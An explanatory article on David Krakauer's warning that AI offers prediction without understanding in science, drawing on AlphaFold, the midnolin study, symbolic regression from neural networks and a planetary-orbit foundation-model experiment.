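# David Krakauer's warning that AI replaces understanding with prediction in science

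## What does Krakauer mean by prediction and understanding?

David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist, has argued since 2020 that physicists used to get accurate predictions together with theories short enough for a person to grasp, but that machine learning is separating the two. He worries that a society content with the predictions will stop supporting the search for the theories.

Krakauer took his doctorate in evolutionary biology at Oxford, according to the podcast Mindscape, and is now president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Researchers there study cells, brains, economies and other complex systems, which are collections of many parts that adapt to their surroundings. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the institute, has written two papers with Krakauer on what large AI models do and don't understand. But the warning about the future of science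 is Krakauer's, and Mitchell has other concerns.

Prediction here means correctly stating what an observer will see, by any method. Understanding, in Krakauer's use, means grasping a phenomenon through a compact description that people can communicate and apply to new cases. Both differ from control, which means bringing about a chosen outcome. For example, brewers controlled fermentation for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

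### Neural networks and effective theories

The models Krakauer has in mind are mostly neural networks. A neural network turns one list of numbers (the pixels of a photograph, say) into another (the odds that the photograph shows a cat) through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Training starts from arbitrary weights. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with an enormous number of examples.

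Researchers call the adjustable numbers parameters. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, put the count at 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 540 billion for Google's PaLM, two language models of that period. Developers can inspect every parameter but learn very little from doing so. Such a model is opaque, meaning that people can check its outputs but can't follow how it produces them. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even computer scientists struggle to explain why an AI system produces a certain output, or why some models do so well on data that wasn't used to train them.

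Theorists in physics usually do the opposite and discard detail. Coarse-graining means replacing many microscopic details with a few summary variables, as when temperature stands in for the motions of molecules. An effective theory makes predictions using only those summary variables. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025; the other Krakauer is John, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins) uses fluids as its example.

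Take water running through a pipe. A litre of it holds about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. To describe them one by one, a physicist needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its momentum, which comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁶ numbers, all of them changing constantly as the molecules collide. No computer can store that. Fluid dynamics gets by with a handful of bulk quantities instead. For smooth flow through a straight round pipe, the volume of water that comes out each second is

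$$Q = \frac{\pi r^4 \, \Delta P}{8 \mu L}$$

where *r* is the pipe's radius, *L* its length, Δ*P* the difference in pressure between its ends, and μ the viscosity, or thickness, of the fluid. Everything about the molecules that matters for this question has gone into μ, which a student can measure in an afternoon. Double the radius and the flow rises sixteenfold. The formula works for olive oil too, with a different value of μ, and a plumber can use it without having heard of molecules. It has limits, since fast water turns turbulent and then the formula fails, but fluid dynamics also supplies a rough threshold for when to expect that.

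An engineer could train a neural network on a million measurements of pipes, and it may well predict the flow as accurately as the formula does. Its weights must contain some equivalent of *r*⁴, but nobody can read it off or teach it to an apprentice, and nobody knows whether it holds for a pipe ten times wider than any in the data. In Krakauer's terms, the engineer has prediction without understanding. Pipes are an easy case because a formula exists, but Krakauer is interested in subjects where there may not be one.

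### Why the two came apart

Krakauer set out the problem in "At the limits of thought", an essay in the magazine *Aeon* that the Santa Fe Institute dates to April 20, 2020. According to the institute's summary, scientists had long used instruments such as telescopes and mathematical models to deepen their understanding, whereas many of the new tools predict well in ways that scientists can't understand. Mind Matters' *Will Ideas or Algorithms Rule Science Tomorrow?* (2020) reprints long passages of the essay, including Krakauer's claim that, now that data are so plentiful, "the link between understanding and prediction no longer holds true". His example is genomics, where a study can record hundreds of parameters, such as patient, cell type, gene and location, and tie a disease to thousands of factors that might matter. The resulting predictions are often right, but it is nearly impossible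 to reconstruct how the model arrived at them. He says that people now face a choice about which kind of knowledge matters more. Still, he ends the essay hopeful that the two can be combined, and expects the most successful knowledge of the future to harmonise the human wish to understand with what machines produce.

Krakauer sharpened the distinction in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, separating fine-grained models, which have practical value because they predict, from coarse-grained theories, which let people understand. The transcript is undated, but the speakers discuss GPT-4 and a draft paper not yet in print, which places the interview in 2023, before October. Krakauer was responding to the host, Rutt, who had proposed that science was splitting into a theory-driven kind and a data-driven kind, a division Krakauer thought was drawn in the wrong place. He regards it as luck that in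 physics the fundamental theory was also the useful one. From now on, he suggested, a student of a single topic might have to take one class to understand it and another to learn how to use it.

*Unifying complexity science and machine learning* (Krakauer, 2023) starts from a 1960 essay in which the physicist Eugene Wigner marvelled at how well short pieces of mathematics fit the physical world. Krakauer finds the reverse in biology, anthropology and economics, where few mathematical theories come anywhere near the precision of physics. He calls this the "Wigner reversal".

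His explanation is history. The laws of physics allow many outcomes equally, and physicists say a symmetry is broken when a system settles into one of them. For example, physics doesn't determine which side of the road people drive on, but once a country has picked the left, its cars, junctions and habits all reflect that choice, and anyone who wants to predict its traffic has to know about it. Cells, languages and economies obey the laws of physics, but they are also the product of many such "frozen accidents", which those laws don't determine. By contrast, a few averages are enough to describe a gas in a box, because it moves through its possible arrangements until its starting point no longer matters. Krakauer borrows an image from Richard Feynman, who compared the physicist to someone watching a game of chess. The spectator could learn every rule and still not know why a player made a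 particular move. Beyond what Krakauer calls the "Feynman limit", the accumulated moves matter so much that the rules explain little.

Krakauer told Rutt that living things and societies have real regularities, but that these are high-dimensional, meaning that stating one takes a very large number of variables at once. They can't be written as a short equation like Newton's second law, and a network may use a trillion parameters to capture them. He argues that huge networks succeed because these regularities are there to be found, so the networks' success is evidence about what complex systems are like. Rutt gave the example of language, where researchers had spent years writing parsing rules by hand with modest results before networks trained on masses of text did better. His other example was AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins.

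The 2023 paper sorts theories by how many dimensions the phenomenon has and how many parameters the model has. A theory of gravity is low on both, and a large neural network is high on both. Krakauer would like a theory with few parameters for a phenomenon with many dimensions, which requires good coarse-grained variables. Complexity scientists sometimes find these by taking averages. Krakauer mentioned to Rutt the work of his colleague Geoffrey West, who studies how bodies scale with size and looks at bulk properties instead of tracing the flow through every artery. But Krakauer admitted that averages can discard too much, and he thinks neural networks could help with this. *Unifying complexity science and machine learning* contrasts a "fine-grained paradigm of prediction" with a "coarse-grained paradigm of understanding", then proposes joining them under a principle he names "Meta-Ockham",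 with methods that include symbolic regression, a search for short formulas.

### More with less

In 2022 Mitchell and Krakauer used the history of astronomy to defend the idea that understanding must be compact. Ptolemy accounted for the planets' paths with circles moving on circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton gave a short causal account of the motion in terms of gravity. Each step left people with less to remember and let them handle more. Krakauer said in the Rutt interview that if Tycho Brahe, the astronomer whose observations Kepler worked from, had owned a powerful computer, he would never have hired Kepler. Nobody can test that claim, but it shows why abundant computing power bothers Krakauer. In his view, people compress because their memories and powers of calculation are poor, and a scientist without those limits would have had little reason to look for an inverse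 square law.

In the 2025 paper, Krakauer and colleagues turn this into a definition of intelligence. They separate capability, which is success at a task, from intelligence, which is the use of coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with little effort. A pocket calculator is very capable but not intelligent, because it can't notice that two of its procedures resemble each other or adapt one of them to a new purpose. A physicist who has learned the inverse square law for gravity can apply it by analogy to electric charge and to sound. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", and they call explaining more by adding more special-purpose ideas "more with more". Krakauer was harsher in a July 2025 interview, where he said that current AI does "less with more", according to the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Large Language Models and Emergence*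 (2025).

Much of the paper concerns the word "emergence", which AI researchers had used for skills that appear suddenly as models grow. On three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Krakauer and colleagues reply that a jump in a score doesn't show what has changed inside the model. They want to keep the word for cases in which a network has formed new coarse-grained variables and uses them, as a physicist uses pressure. One candidate is a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to form an internal picture of the board. Another group argued that this picture was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence remains unproven.

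Communication matters as much to them as compression. People teach mathematics by drawing a few figures or writing symbols on a page, not by copying the connections between their neurons. The paper cites experiments in which monkeys and humans learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both species developed a pattern of brain activity that tracked which set applied. Humans could also acquire the pattern within minutes from a spoken instruction.

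Under this definition, no result, however impressive, can by itself show that a machine is intelligent. In 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the basic equations of fluid flow, can break down. Beisbart lists the result among the recent successes of AI, and adds that disputes about the discovery remain. By the 2025 criteria, the proof demonstrates capability, but to show intelligence one would have to know how the agents reached it and whether they could apply the ideas to other problems. The authors concede that some problems may have no elegant solution, and that brute force will be extraordinarily useful for those.

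### Mitchell's question

Krakauer asks whether people will still understand the world once machines predict it, while Mitchell mostly asks whether the machines understand anything and how anyone could tell. In a column for Quanta Magazine (2021), she described how programs had done on a test that asks what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The designers meant the questions to be impossible to answer by searching the web. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, little better than guessing, but by 2020 GPT-3 was getting nearly 90%.

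Such high scores can mislead. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test of reasoning about arguments on which a language model called BERT came close to human performance. Another group then noticed that words such as "not" helped give away the answers, and without those cues BERT did no better than chance. Mitchell and Krakauer still allowed that prediction from statistical patterns on a vast scale might count as a new form of understanding, a more generous view than Krakauer and colleagues took three years later.

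Mitchell has kept some of that openness. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She would borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since neither can explain what they are thinking. The interview also discusses a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading its questioners' body language. These points concern how to judge a machine, and don't commit Mitchell to any view about whether society will keep paying for theory.

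### The argument in steps

Assembled from what Krakauer wrote and said between 2020 and 2025, the warning runs as follows.

1. Complex systems resist compact theory. Cells, languages and societies carry the accidents of a long history, and short mathematical laws capture little of it.
2. Large models predict such systems anyway, because the regularities exist and a model with enough parameters can fit them.
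3. These models are opaque. People can check the predictions but can't reconstruct the reasons for them.
4. Understanding needs descriptions that are compact enough for people to communicate and to apply to new cases. Here Krakauer has Mitchell as a co-author, in both 2022 and 2025.
5. Society pays mainly for what is useful. Physics was useful and illuminating at once, which gave science what Krakauer described to Rutt as a period of grace. He and Christopher Kempes return to the gap between usefulness and understanding in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026).
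6. So once opaque models supply the useful predictions, the search for theory may lose its support. Krakauer put this to Rutt as a question: will society tolerate a science whose only product is understanding?

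## Did AlphaFold solve the protein folding problem?

AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that Rutt brought up with Krakauer, is a good test of the warning because it succeeded in a field where researchers had spent decades looking for a workable theory. Two of its developers at Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and many headlines credited them with solving "the protein folding problem". Whether they did depends on which problem the phrase refers to.

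A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists use one name for three questions about this:

- Structure prediction: what shape will a given sequence take?
- The pathway: how does the chain reach that shape, and why so quickly?
- The forces: which physical interactions make that shape the stable one?

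AlphaFold predicts the shape of most proteins that have a single stable one. It tells biologists very little about the pathway or the forces.

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal explained in 1969 why the pathway is a puzzle. In a simple version of his calculation, each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, giving 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible arrangements. A chain that tried ten trillion every second would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years. Real proteins fold in microseconds to seconds, so they can't be searching at random. The pathway also matters to medicine. Harvard Medicine (2024) lists Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and cystic fibrosis among the diseases that result partly from faulty folding.

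Physicists know the forces that fold a protein, such as hydrogen bonds and the tendency of oily groups to bunch together away from water, but adding them up is hard. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons why simulation had struggled: it takes too much computation even for a medium-sized protein, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and the models of the physics aren't accurate enough. By about 2010, according to the commentary *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to turn to statistical methods based on evolution.

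### From sequence to shape

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences, which contain clues about shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, even when they sit far apart along the chain. Positions that change together across species are therefore probably neighbours. The program can also use the shapes of related proteins if experimenters have already measured them.

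The largest part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, which comes to represent how the two sit relative to each other. Over 48 successive blocks, the network uses each table to update the other. It also compares pairs in threes, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be 20 apart. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)

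Another part, the structure module, turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate, free-floating piece, starts with all the pieces at a single point, and moves and rotates them into place over several rounds. The network then runs again with its own output as input, a step the developers call recycling. The final output is a position for every atom except the hydrogens, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

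AlphaFold's developers trained it on structures that experimenters had released through the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, by April 2018. They then used a trained version to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained the network again from scratch on a mixture of these and the experimental structures.

Jumper and colleagues also converted the output of every block into a shape to see how the prediction develops. With 48 blocks and four passes, this gives 192 shapes per protein. For some proteins, the network finds the right shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranges the pieces until nearly the end. These shapes are steps in a calculation, so they aren't evidence of how a real protein folds. A real chain never starts with all its amino acids in one place, and it doesn't break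 into pieces that move separately. The training also didn't reward the network for passing through realistic stages.

### The 2020 blind test

Every two years, researchers compete in CASP, a contest to predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet made public. The 14th round ran from May to July 2020. One way to score an entry is to lay the predicted chain over the measured one and compute

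$$\text{r.m.s.d.} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^{\,2}}$$

where *N* is the number of amino acids compared and *dᵢ* is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of the central carbon atom in the *i*-th one. The figures that Jumper and colleagues report leave out the worst-fitting 5%.

AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. The review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports the organisers' summed scores as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up.

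The network was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 chains that were newer than its training data and had no close relative in it, and found a median error of 1.46 Å. Over 10,795 chains, the accuracy it predicted for its own structures had a correlation of 0.76 with their actual accuracy. Predicting the structure of a chain of 384 amino acids took about a minute on one graphics processor. Determining a structure in the laboratory took about a year and $100,000, according to TBPN's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025). DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

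### The argument over "solved"

The contest's organisers declared structure prediction solved for single protein chains, according to the blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. DeepMind called AlphaFold a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology, and much of the press took this to mean that it had solved protein folding in general. A rebuttal, *No, DeepMind has not solved protein folding* (2020), appeared within days. In *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, a Chemistry World columnist admired the achievement but wrote that chemists had made no sudden leap in understanding why proteins fold as they do. In his account, AlphaFold recognises familiar coils, loops and sheets and assembles them, usually correctly.

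Most of this dispute is about what "the protein folding problem" means. Jumper and colleagues claimed only "the structure prediction component" of it, and the Nobel committee's press release defined the 50-year-old problem as predicting structures. *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, a later opinion article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, treats predicting a protein's structure and explaining how it folds as different questions with different challenges. Hardly anyone who distinguishes them disputes that AlphaFold 2 was a breakthrough in predicting structures, or believes that it explained how proteins fold.

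### What is still hard in 2026

According to *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026), AlphaFold 2 still can't reliably predict the structure of disordered regions, many complexes of several chains, and proteins that switch between shapes.

Disordered regions have no fixed shape, so no single set of coordinates can describe them. The developers trained AlphaFold 2 to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, so its output is static even though proteins move. It also does worse when a chain gets its shape mainly from contact with other chains, or when the databases hold fewer than about 30 related sequences. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drugs and other small molecules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this matters because what a protein does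 generally depends on what it binds to.

Proteins that switch shapes reveal the most about what the network has learned. Some researchers had got AlphaFold 2 to produce both shapes of such proteins, which it might do because it had learned general principles of folding or because both shapes were in its training data. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* checked the public training list of OpenFold, an independent copy of AlphaFold 2, and found all of these shapes there. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, followed up with a version of the network trained on fewer structures and also traced some of the successes to the training set.

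Other experiments suggest that AlphaFold 2 does generalise, rather than just looking up shapes it has already seen. They used OpenFold, which is a fair stand-in for AlphaFold 2. *OpenProteinSet* reports that on 90 targets from the next contest, OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6. When OpenFold's developers left large families of shapes out of the training data, the model still predicted unseen shapes fairly well, though how well depended on what they had left out. But what AlphaFold 2 has learned about folding seems to work much better for finding one stable shape than for finding a second.

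### How much knowledge went in

On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt said that AlphaFold provides "zero theoretical insight". Krakauer, who called the system "DeepFold", pushed back. He said that symmetries, conservation laws and much human expertise go into such models, and that people overlook this when they call the result pure induction. He didn't claim that a theory comes out of the model. He also mentioned Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate on the institute's faculty, who advises companies in the field. The published description of Krakauer's July 2025 interview doesn't mention AlphaFold, and there seem to be no other direct remarks on it by Krakauer, and none by Mitchell.

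One can test Krakauer's point by removing parts of AlphaFold. Jumper described such experiments in a June interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026). By his recollection, AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 points more than the first AlphaFold on a 100-point scale. One component builds in a spatial symmetry, so rotating the protein doesn't change its predicted shape. Outsiders often credited the breakthrough to this component, but removing it lowered the score by only about two points. When the team removed both it and recycling, the score fell by perhaps 12 to 15. Jumper said the team had solved most problems in two ways, so the system could lose one solution but not both.

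Those numbers are approximate, since Jumper was speaking from memory and the 2021 paper plots the removals on a chart without stating the scores in its text. But the paper gives exact figures for a different test, and they follow the same pattern. Removing one large sequence database lowered the mean score by 0.4 points, removing another lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1.

Jumper also said that the first two versions of AlphaFold used the same training data, so the improvement came from the design. He cited a laboratory that retrained AlphaFold 2 on 1% of the Protein Data Bank and found that it still beat the first AlphaFold. He therefore considers the new ideas in AlphaFold 2 equivalent to a hundredfold increase in data. He gave the numbers as roughly 15,000 structures out of 150,000, which is 10%, but 1% is almost certainly correct. The OpenFold team trained on sets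 as small as 1,000 structures, out of about 132,000, and TBPN also quotes Jumper as saying 1%, of 140,000.

So Krakauer was right about the expertise, but the symmetry he stressed seems to have contributed only a little. The team even left out some physics on purpose. They didn't program in the distance between neighbouring amino acids, about 1.3 Å from atom to atom, because the network would easily learn it from the data. Much of their expertise concerned how networks learn about proteins. At one stage, for example, they deleted a whole type of layer, and the smaller model was more accurate. None of this is a theory of folding, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* likewise observes that AlphaFold 2 doesn't explicitly derive its structures from a compact theory.

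### Jumper's answer and the case of midnolin

In the same interview, Jumper distinguished between prediction, control and understanding. He said that understanding is like prediction with a human in the loop, and that the facts behind it have to be few enough to fit on an index card and pass on to someone else. This view of understanding is close to Krakauer's definition. Jumper thinks that systems such as AlphaFold can predict and perhaps control, but that "we have to derive our own understanding at this moment". He suggested that people could do so by studying the 200 million predicted structures as well as the 200,000 measured ones.

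One of his examples was midnolin, a human protein that almost nobody had studied. In *The midnolin-proteasome pathway catches proteins for ubiquitination-independent degradation*, Gu, Nardone and colleagues (2023) studied how cells get rid of certain short-lived proteins that switch genes on briefly after a stimulus. Cells usually mark unwanted proteins with a small tag called ubiquitin, which sends them to the proteasome, which breaks them down. Some of the short-lived gene-activating proteins seemed not to need the tag.

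The team disabled genes across the whole genome, one per cell, and searched for cells in which EGR1 or FosB, two of the short-lived proteins, lasted longer than usual. The gene for midnolin was the top result in both searches. Further experiments showed that midnolin attaches to both the short-lived proteins and the proteasome, and that it still works when a drug blocks ubiquitin tagging.

Gu and colleagues used AlphaFold only at this point. It predicted that two distant stretches of the midnolin chain fold together into a kind of clamp, which the team named the Catch domain. They then used AlphaFold to predict the structure of midnolin together with IRF4, one of its targets. In the prediction, a floppy stretch of IRF4 stiffened into a flat strand and slotted into the clamp. The team ran the same prediction for the 508 proteins that midnolin had destabilised most, and 205 fitted this pattern.

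Then they went back to the laboratory. When they cut the predicted strand out of several targets, midnolin could no longer hold or destroy any of them. Changing single amino acids in IRF4 that should keep the strand from forming, or from fitting the clamp, had the same effect. They also attached strands from three of the targets to an unrelated fluorescent protein, and midnolin caught and destroyed that as well. (In Jumper's retelling, the deletion worked fully in nine cases out of about ten, and the tenth protein turned out to have a second strand. The paper reports success in each case, and identifies FosB as a protein with more than one.)

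The explanation would fit on Jumper's index card: midnolin grips a floppy, oily stretch of its target and carries the whole protein to the proteasome, which breaks it down. It also applies to new cases, since a biologist can look for such stretches in other proteins. So an opaque model helped people reach understanding in Krakauer's sense. But AlphaFold supplied only one step, a very good guess at the mechanism, after genetic screens had found the protein and before experiments confirmed the guess. The team came to understand midnolin without needing to know why AlphaFold's guess was right, and they still don't know why.

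### Can a prediction nobody can explain be knowledge?

Midnolin's discoverers tested what AlphaFold suggested, but many researchers take a structure from the database and simply use it. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether such a prediction counts as scientific knowledge. She sets out three claims, each plausible, that can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
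2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Zakharova keeps the first claim because scientists rely on predicted structures much as they rely on measured ones. She defends the second with the example of black holes. Physicists knew about black holes for decades before they had direct evidence, but only because general relativity, a well-tested theory, implied that they exist. A guru with a good record of forecasting Nobel-winning discoveries would not have that kind of knowledge.

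Zakharova rejects the third claim. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social institution. On his account, something counts as scientific knowledge if one can state it as a proposition, science has ways of filtering out errors in it, and it feeds into further work. No individual has to have it in mind, just as a library book can contain knowledge that nobody remembers. Zakharova goes further and argues that the book can contain knowledge even if no human can ever read it.

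*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* acknowledges that her solution keeps the first two claims only by supposing that AlphaFold has implicitly learned something like a principle of folding. Zakharova leaves open whether this is the real principle or a set of shortcuts. The work on shape-switching proteins makes shortcuts look more likely, at least for those proteins.

A more modest response is to loosen the second claim and let a prediction count if it comes from enough data with good enough checks. Zakharova objects that this only repeats that AlphaFold is reliable. Knowing the odds of a lottery, she says, doesn't tell you whether your own ticket will lose. But a lottery gives every ticket the same odds, whereas AlphaFold gives each part of each protein its own confidence score, and researchers have compared those scores with thousands of measured structures. These comparisons also partly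 answer Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion*, which disputes Zakharova's conclusion and points out that experimenters could never verify more than a fraction of the 200 million predictions. Experimenters can learn how far to trust a given score without checking every structure, although a sample drawn from proteins that are easy to measure may make the model look more accurate than it is on the rest.

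*Of opaque oracles* also takes AlphaFold 2 as a test case and concludes that depending on opaque AI raises no new problem for theories of how researchers trust one another. Krakauer's standard is more demanding than any of these. Nobody can teach a principle that nobody can state, or apply it to a new problem. So even if Zakharova is right that science now knows how proteins fold, no one understands it by Krakauer's definition.

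## Can understanding be recovered from a predictive model?

On The Jim Rutt Show in 2023, Krakauer suggested that scientists keep the large network for prediction and make a second, much smaller model for understanding. To make the smaller model, they would cut connections from a trained network until removing more would stop it from predicting, then search what remained for short equations. He hopes the result will supply better coarse-grained variables than averages do.

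Rutt doubted that anything so complicated could contain a simple theory. Krakauer himself gave a discouraging example, the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. He said neural networks are terrible at learning these rules from the patterns and use as much machinery as possible, whereas a person would use as little as possible. He considers it an open question whether the large network contains a small one that works.

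Krakauer's best evidence that understanding can be recovered from a predictive model was the work of the astrophysicist Miles Cranmer, but he described it loosely. He told Rutt that Cranmer's team had trained a network on astronomical data, pruned the network and found a new law for dark energy. The law actually concerns dark matter, the data came from a simulation of the universe, and the team kept the network sparse during training instead of pruning it afterwards.

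### From network to formula

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) began with problems whose answers they knew. They simulated groups of four or eight particles that act on each other through forces such as gravity or springs, and tried to recover the force law from the particles' motion.

1. Build a graph network, which treats each particle as a point and links the points in pairs. One small network takes a pair and outputs a list of numbers, called a message. The program adds up the messages that each particle receives, and another small network turns the total into a prediction of the particle's acceleration. Newton's mechanics has the same layout, with forces between pairs that add up to a net force, but nothing tells the network that a message should be a force.
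2. Train it with a penalty on the messages. Each message has room for 100 numbers, and the penalty makes it costly to use them, so most end up close to zero.
3. Run symbolic regression on each small network separately. The search program combines variables, constants and operations such as multiplication into random formulas, keeps those that are accurate for their length, and mutates and recombines them over many rounds.
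4. Put the formulas in place of the small networks and fit their constants to the data again.

Splitting the problem makes the search feasible. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, but searching for them one at a time means considering only two billion formulas.

The penalty matters just as much. R² measures how well one set of numbers matches another, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no better than guessing the average. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, the R² between the network's messages and the true force was 0.004 without the penalty and 0.990 with it. The team recovered many of the force laws this way, but not all. For electrically charged particles, the penalty didn't help (R² was 0.004), but limiting each message to two numbers from the start worked well (0.947).

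Then they tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the team wanted to predict how much denser than average the universe is around a given halo, using the halos nearby. They trained a graph network on a simulation with 215,854 halos. Its messages turned out to contain just one useful number, and symbolic regression produced

$$\hat{\delta} = k_1 + \frac{S}{k_2 + k_3 M}, \qquad S = \sum_{j} \frac{m_j + k_4}{(k_5 \, r_j)^{k_6} + k_7}$$

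where δ̂ is the predicted excess density at a halo of mass *M*, and the *k*s are seven fitted constants. The sum *S* runs over the neighbouring halos, each with its own mass *m* and distance *r*, and the heavy, close ones count the most. The formula's average error was 0.0882. A formula that scientists had designed by hand, which simply adds up all the mass within a fixed radius, had an error of 0.121.

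Cranmer and colleagues then withheld the densest fifth of the halos from training and repeated the whole procedure, which gave a formula of the same form. The network had a lower error than the formula on the halos it had trained on (0.063 against 0.081), but a higher error on the withheld ones (0.142 against 0.089). Krakauer wants compact theories partly because people can apply them to new cases, and here the formula worked better on new cases than the network it came from.

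But a short formula isn't automatically an explanation. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why close, heavy neighbours should matter, but found other features of the formula "less clear" and left them for later work. Gravity shaped every halo in the simulation, so a compact rule was likely to exist. There may be no such rule for cells or economies, the subjects Krakauer worries about.

### Simplicity in the process

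For those subjects, Krakauer has another idea, "Meta-Ockham". Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Scientists usually apply it to the finished theory, but Krakauer would apply it to the process that generates a theory or an organism.

Krakauer's example is natural selection. Anyone can state it in a few sentences, and the same sentences apply to an elephant and a worm, although both animals are enormously complicated. The rule for training a neural network is also short, but the resulting network may have a trillion parameters. Krakauer told Rutt that natural selection and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, are mathematically equivalent.

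This form of understanding is real but limited. A vet who knows about natural selection still has to learn how an elephant's kidneys work, and someone who knows how DeepMind trained AlphaFold still can't say why it predicted a particular shape. *Unifying complexity science and machine learning* addresses this limit in its abstract by adding a second part to Meta-Ockham, which is that the complicated models produced by simple processes should themselves contain "latent, low-dimensional, regularities" that scientists can study. Krakauer's position therefore still depends on something like Cranmer's method, and on those regularities existing.

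### The orbit experiment

They aren't always there, even when the law is short and the network predicts almost perfectly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which tested whether a network trained only to predict planetary orbits would get from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's law of gravity.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and turned each one into a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet doesn't move.

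To find out what the network had learned, the team trained it further on a small number of examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. A network that already worked with masses and distances should learn this quickly, but its predictions were poor. When the team used symbolic regression to find the formula those predictions followed, they got a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which leaves out distance.

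The test seems sound, because Vafa and colleagues recovered Newton's law all five times when they ran it on a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. They conclude that the transformer relied on a patchwork of shortcuts. They found something similar in networks trained on Othello, the board game from the earlier dispute about internal pictures. When such a network reconstructed the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but in a way that left the legal moves the same. The network had done some coarse-graining, but it had kept only the information needed to predict the next move.

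The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* interprets the orbit result much as Krakauer might, arguing that such a network can predict the movements of lights in the sky but that nobody could use it to send a rocket to the moon. That is fair for this network, but it doesn't follow that other networks have the same limitation. Vafa and colleagues cite a graph network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. They also tried three language models from 2025 on a small version of the task, with mostly poor results, but those results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

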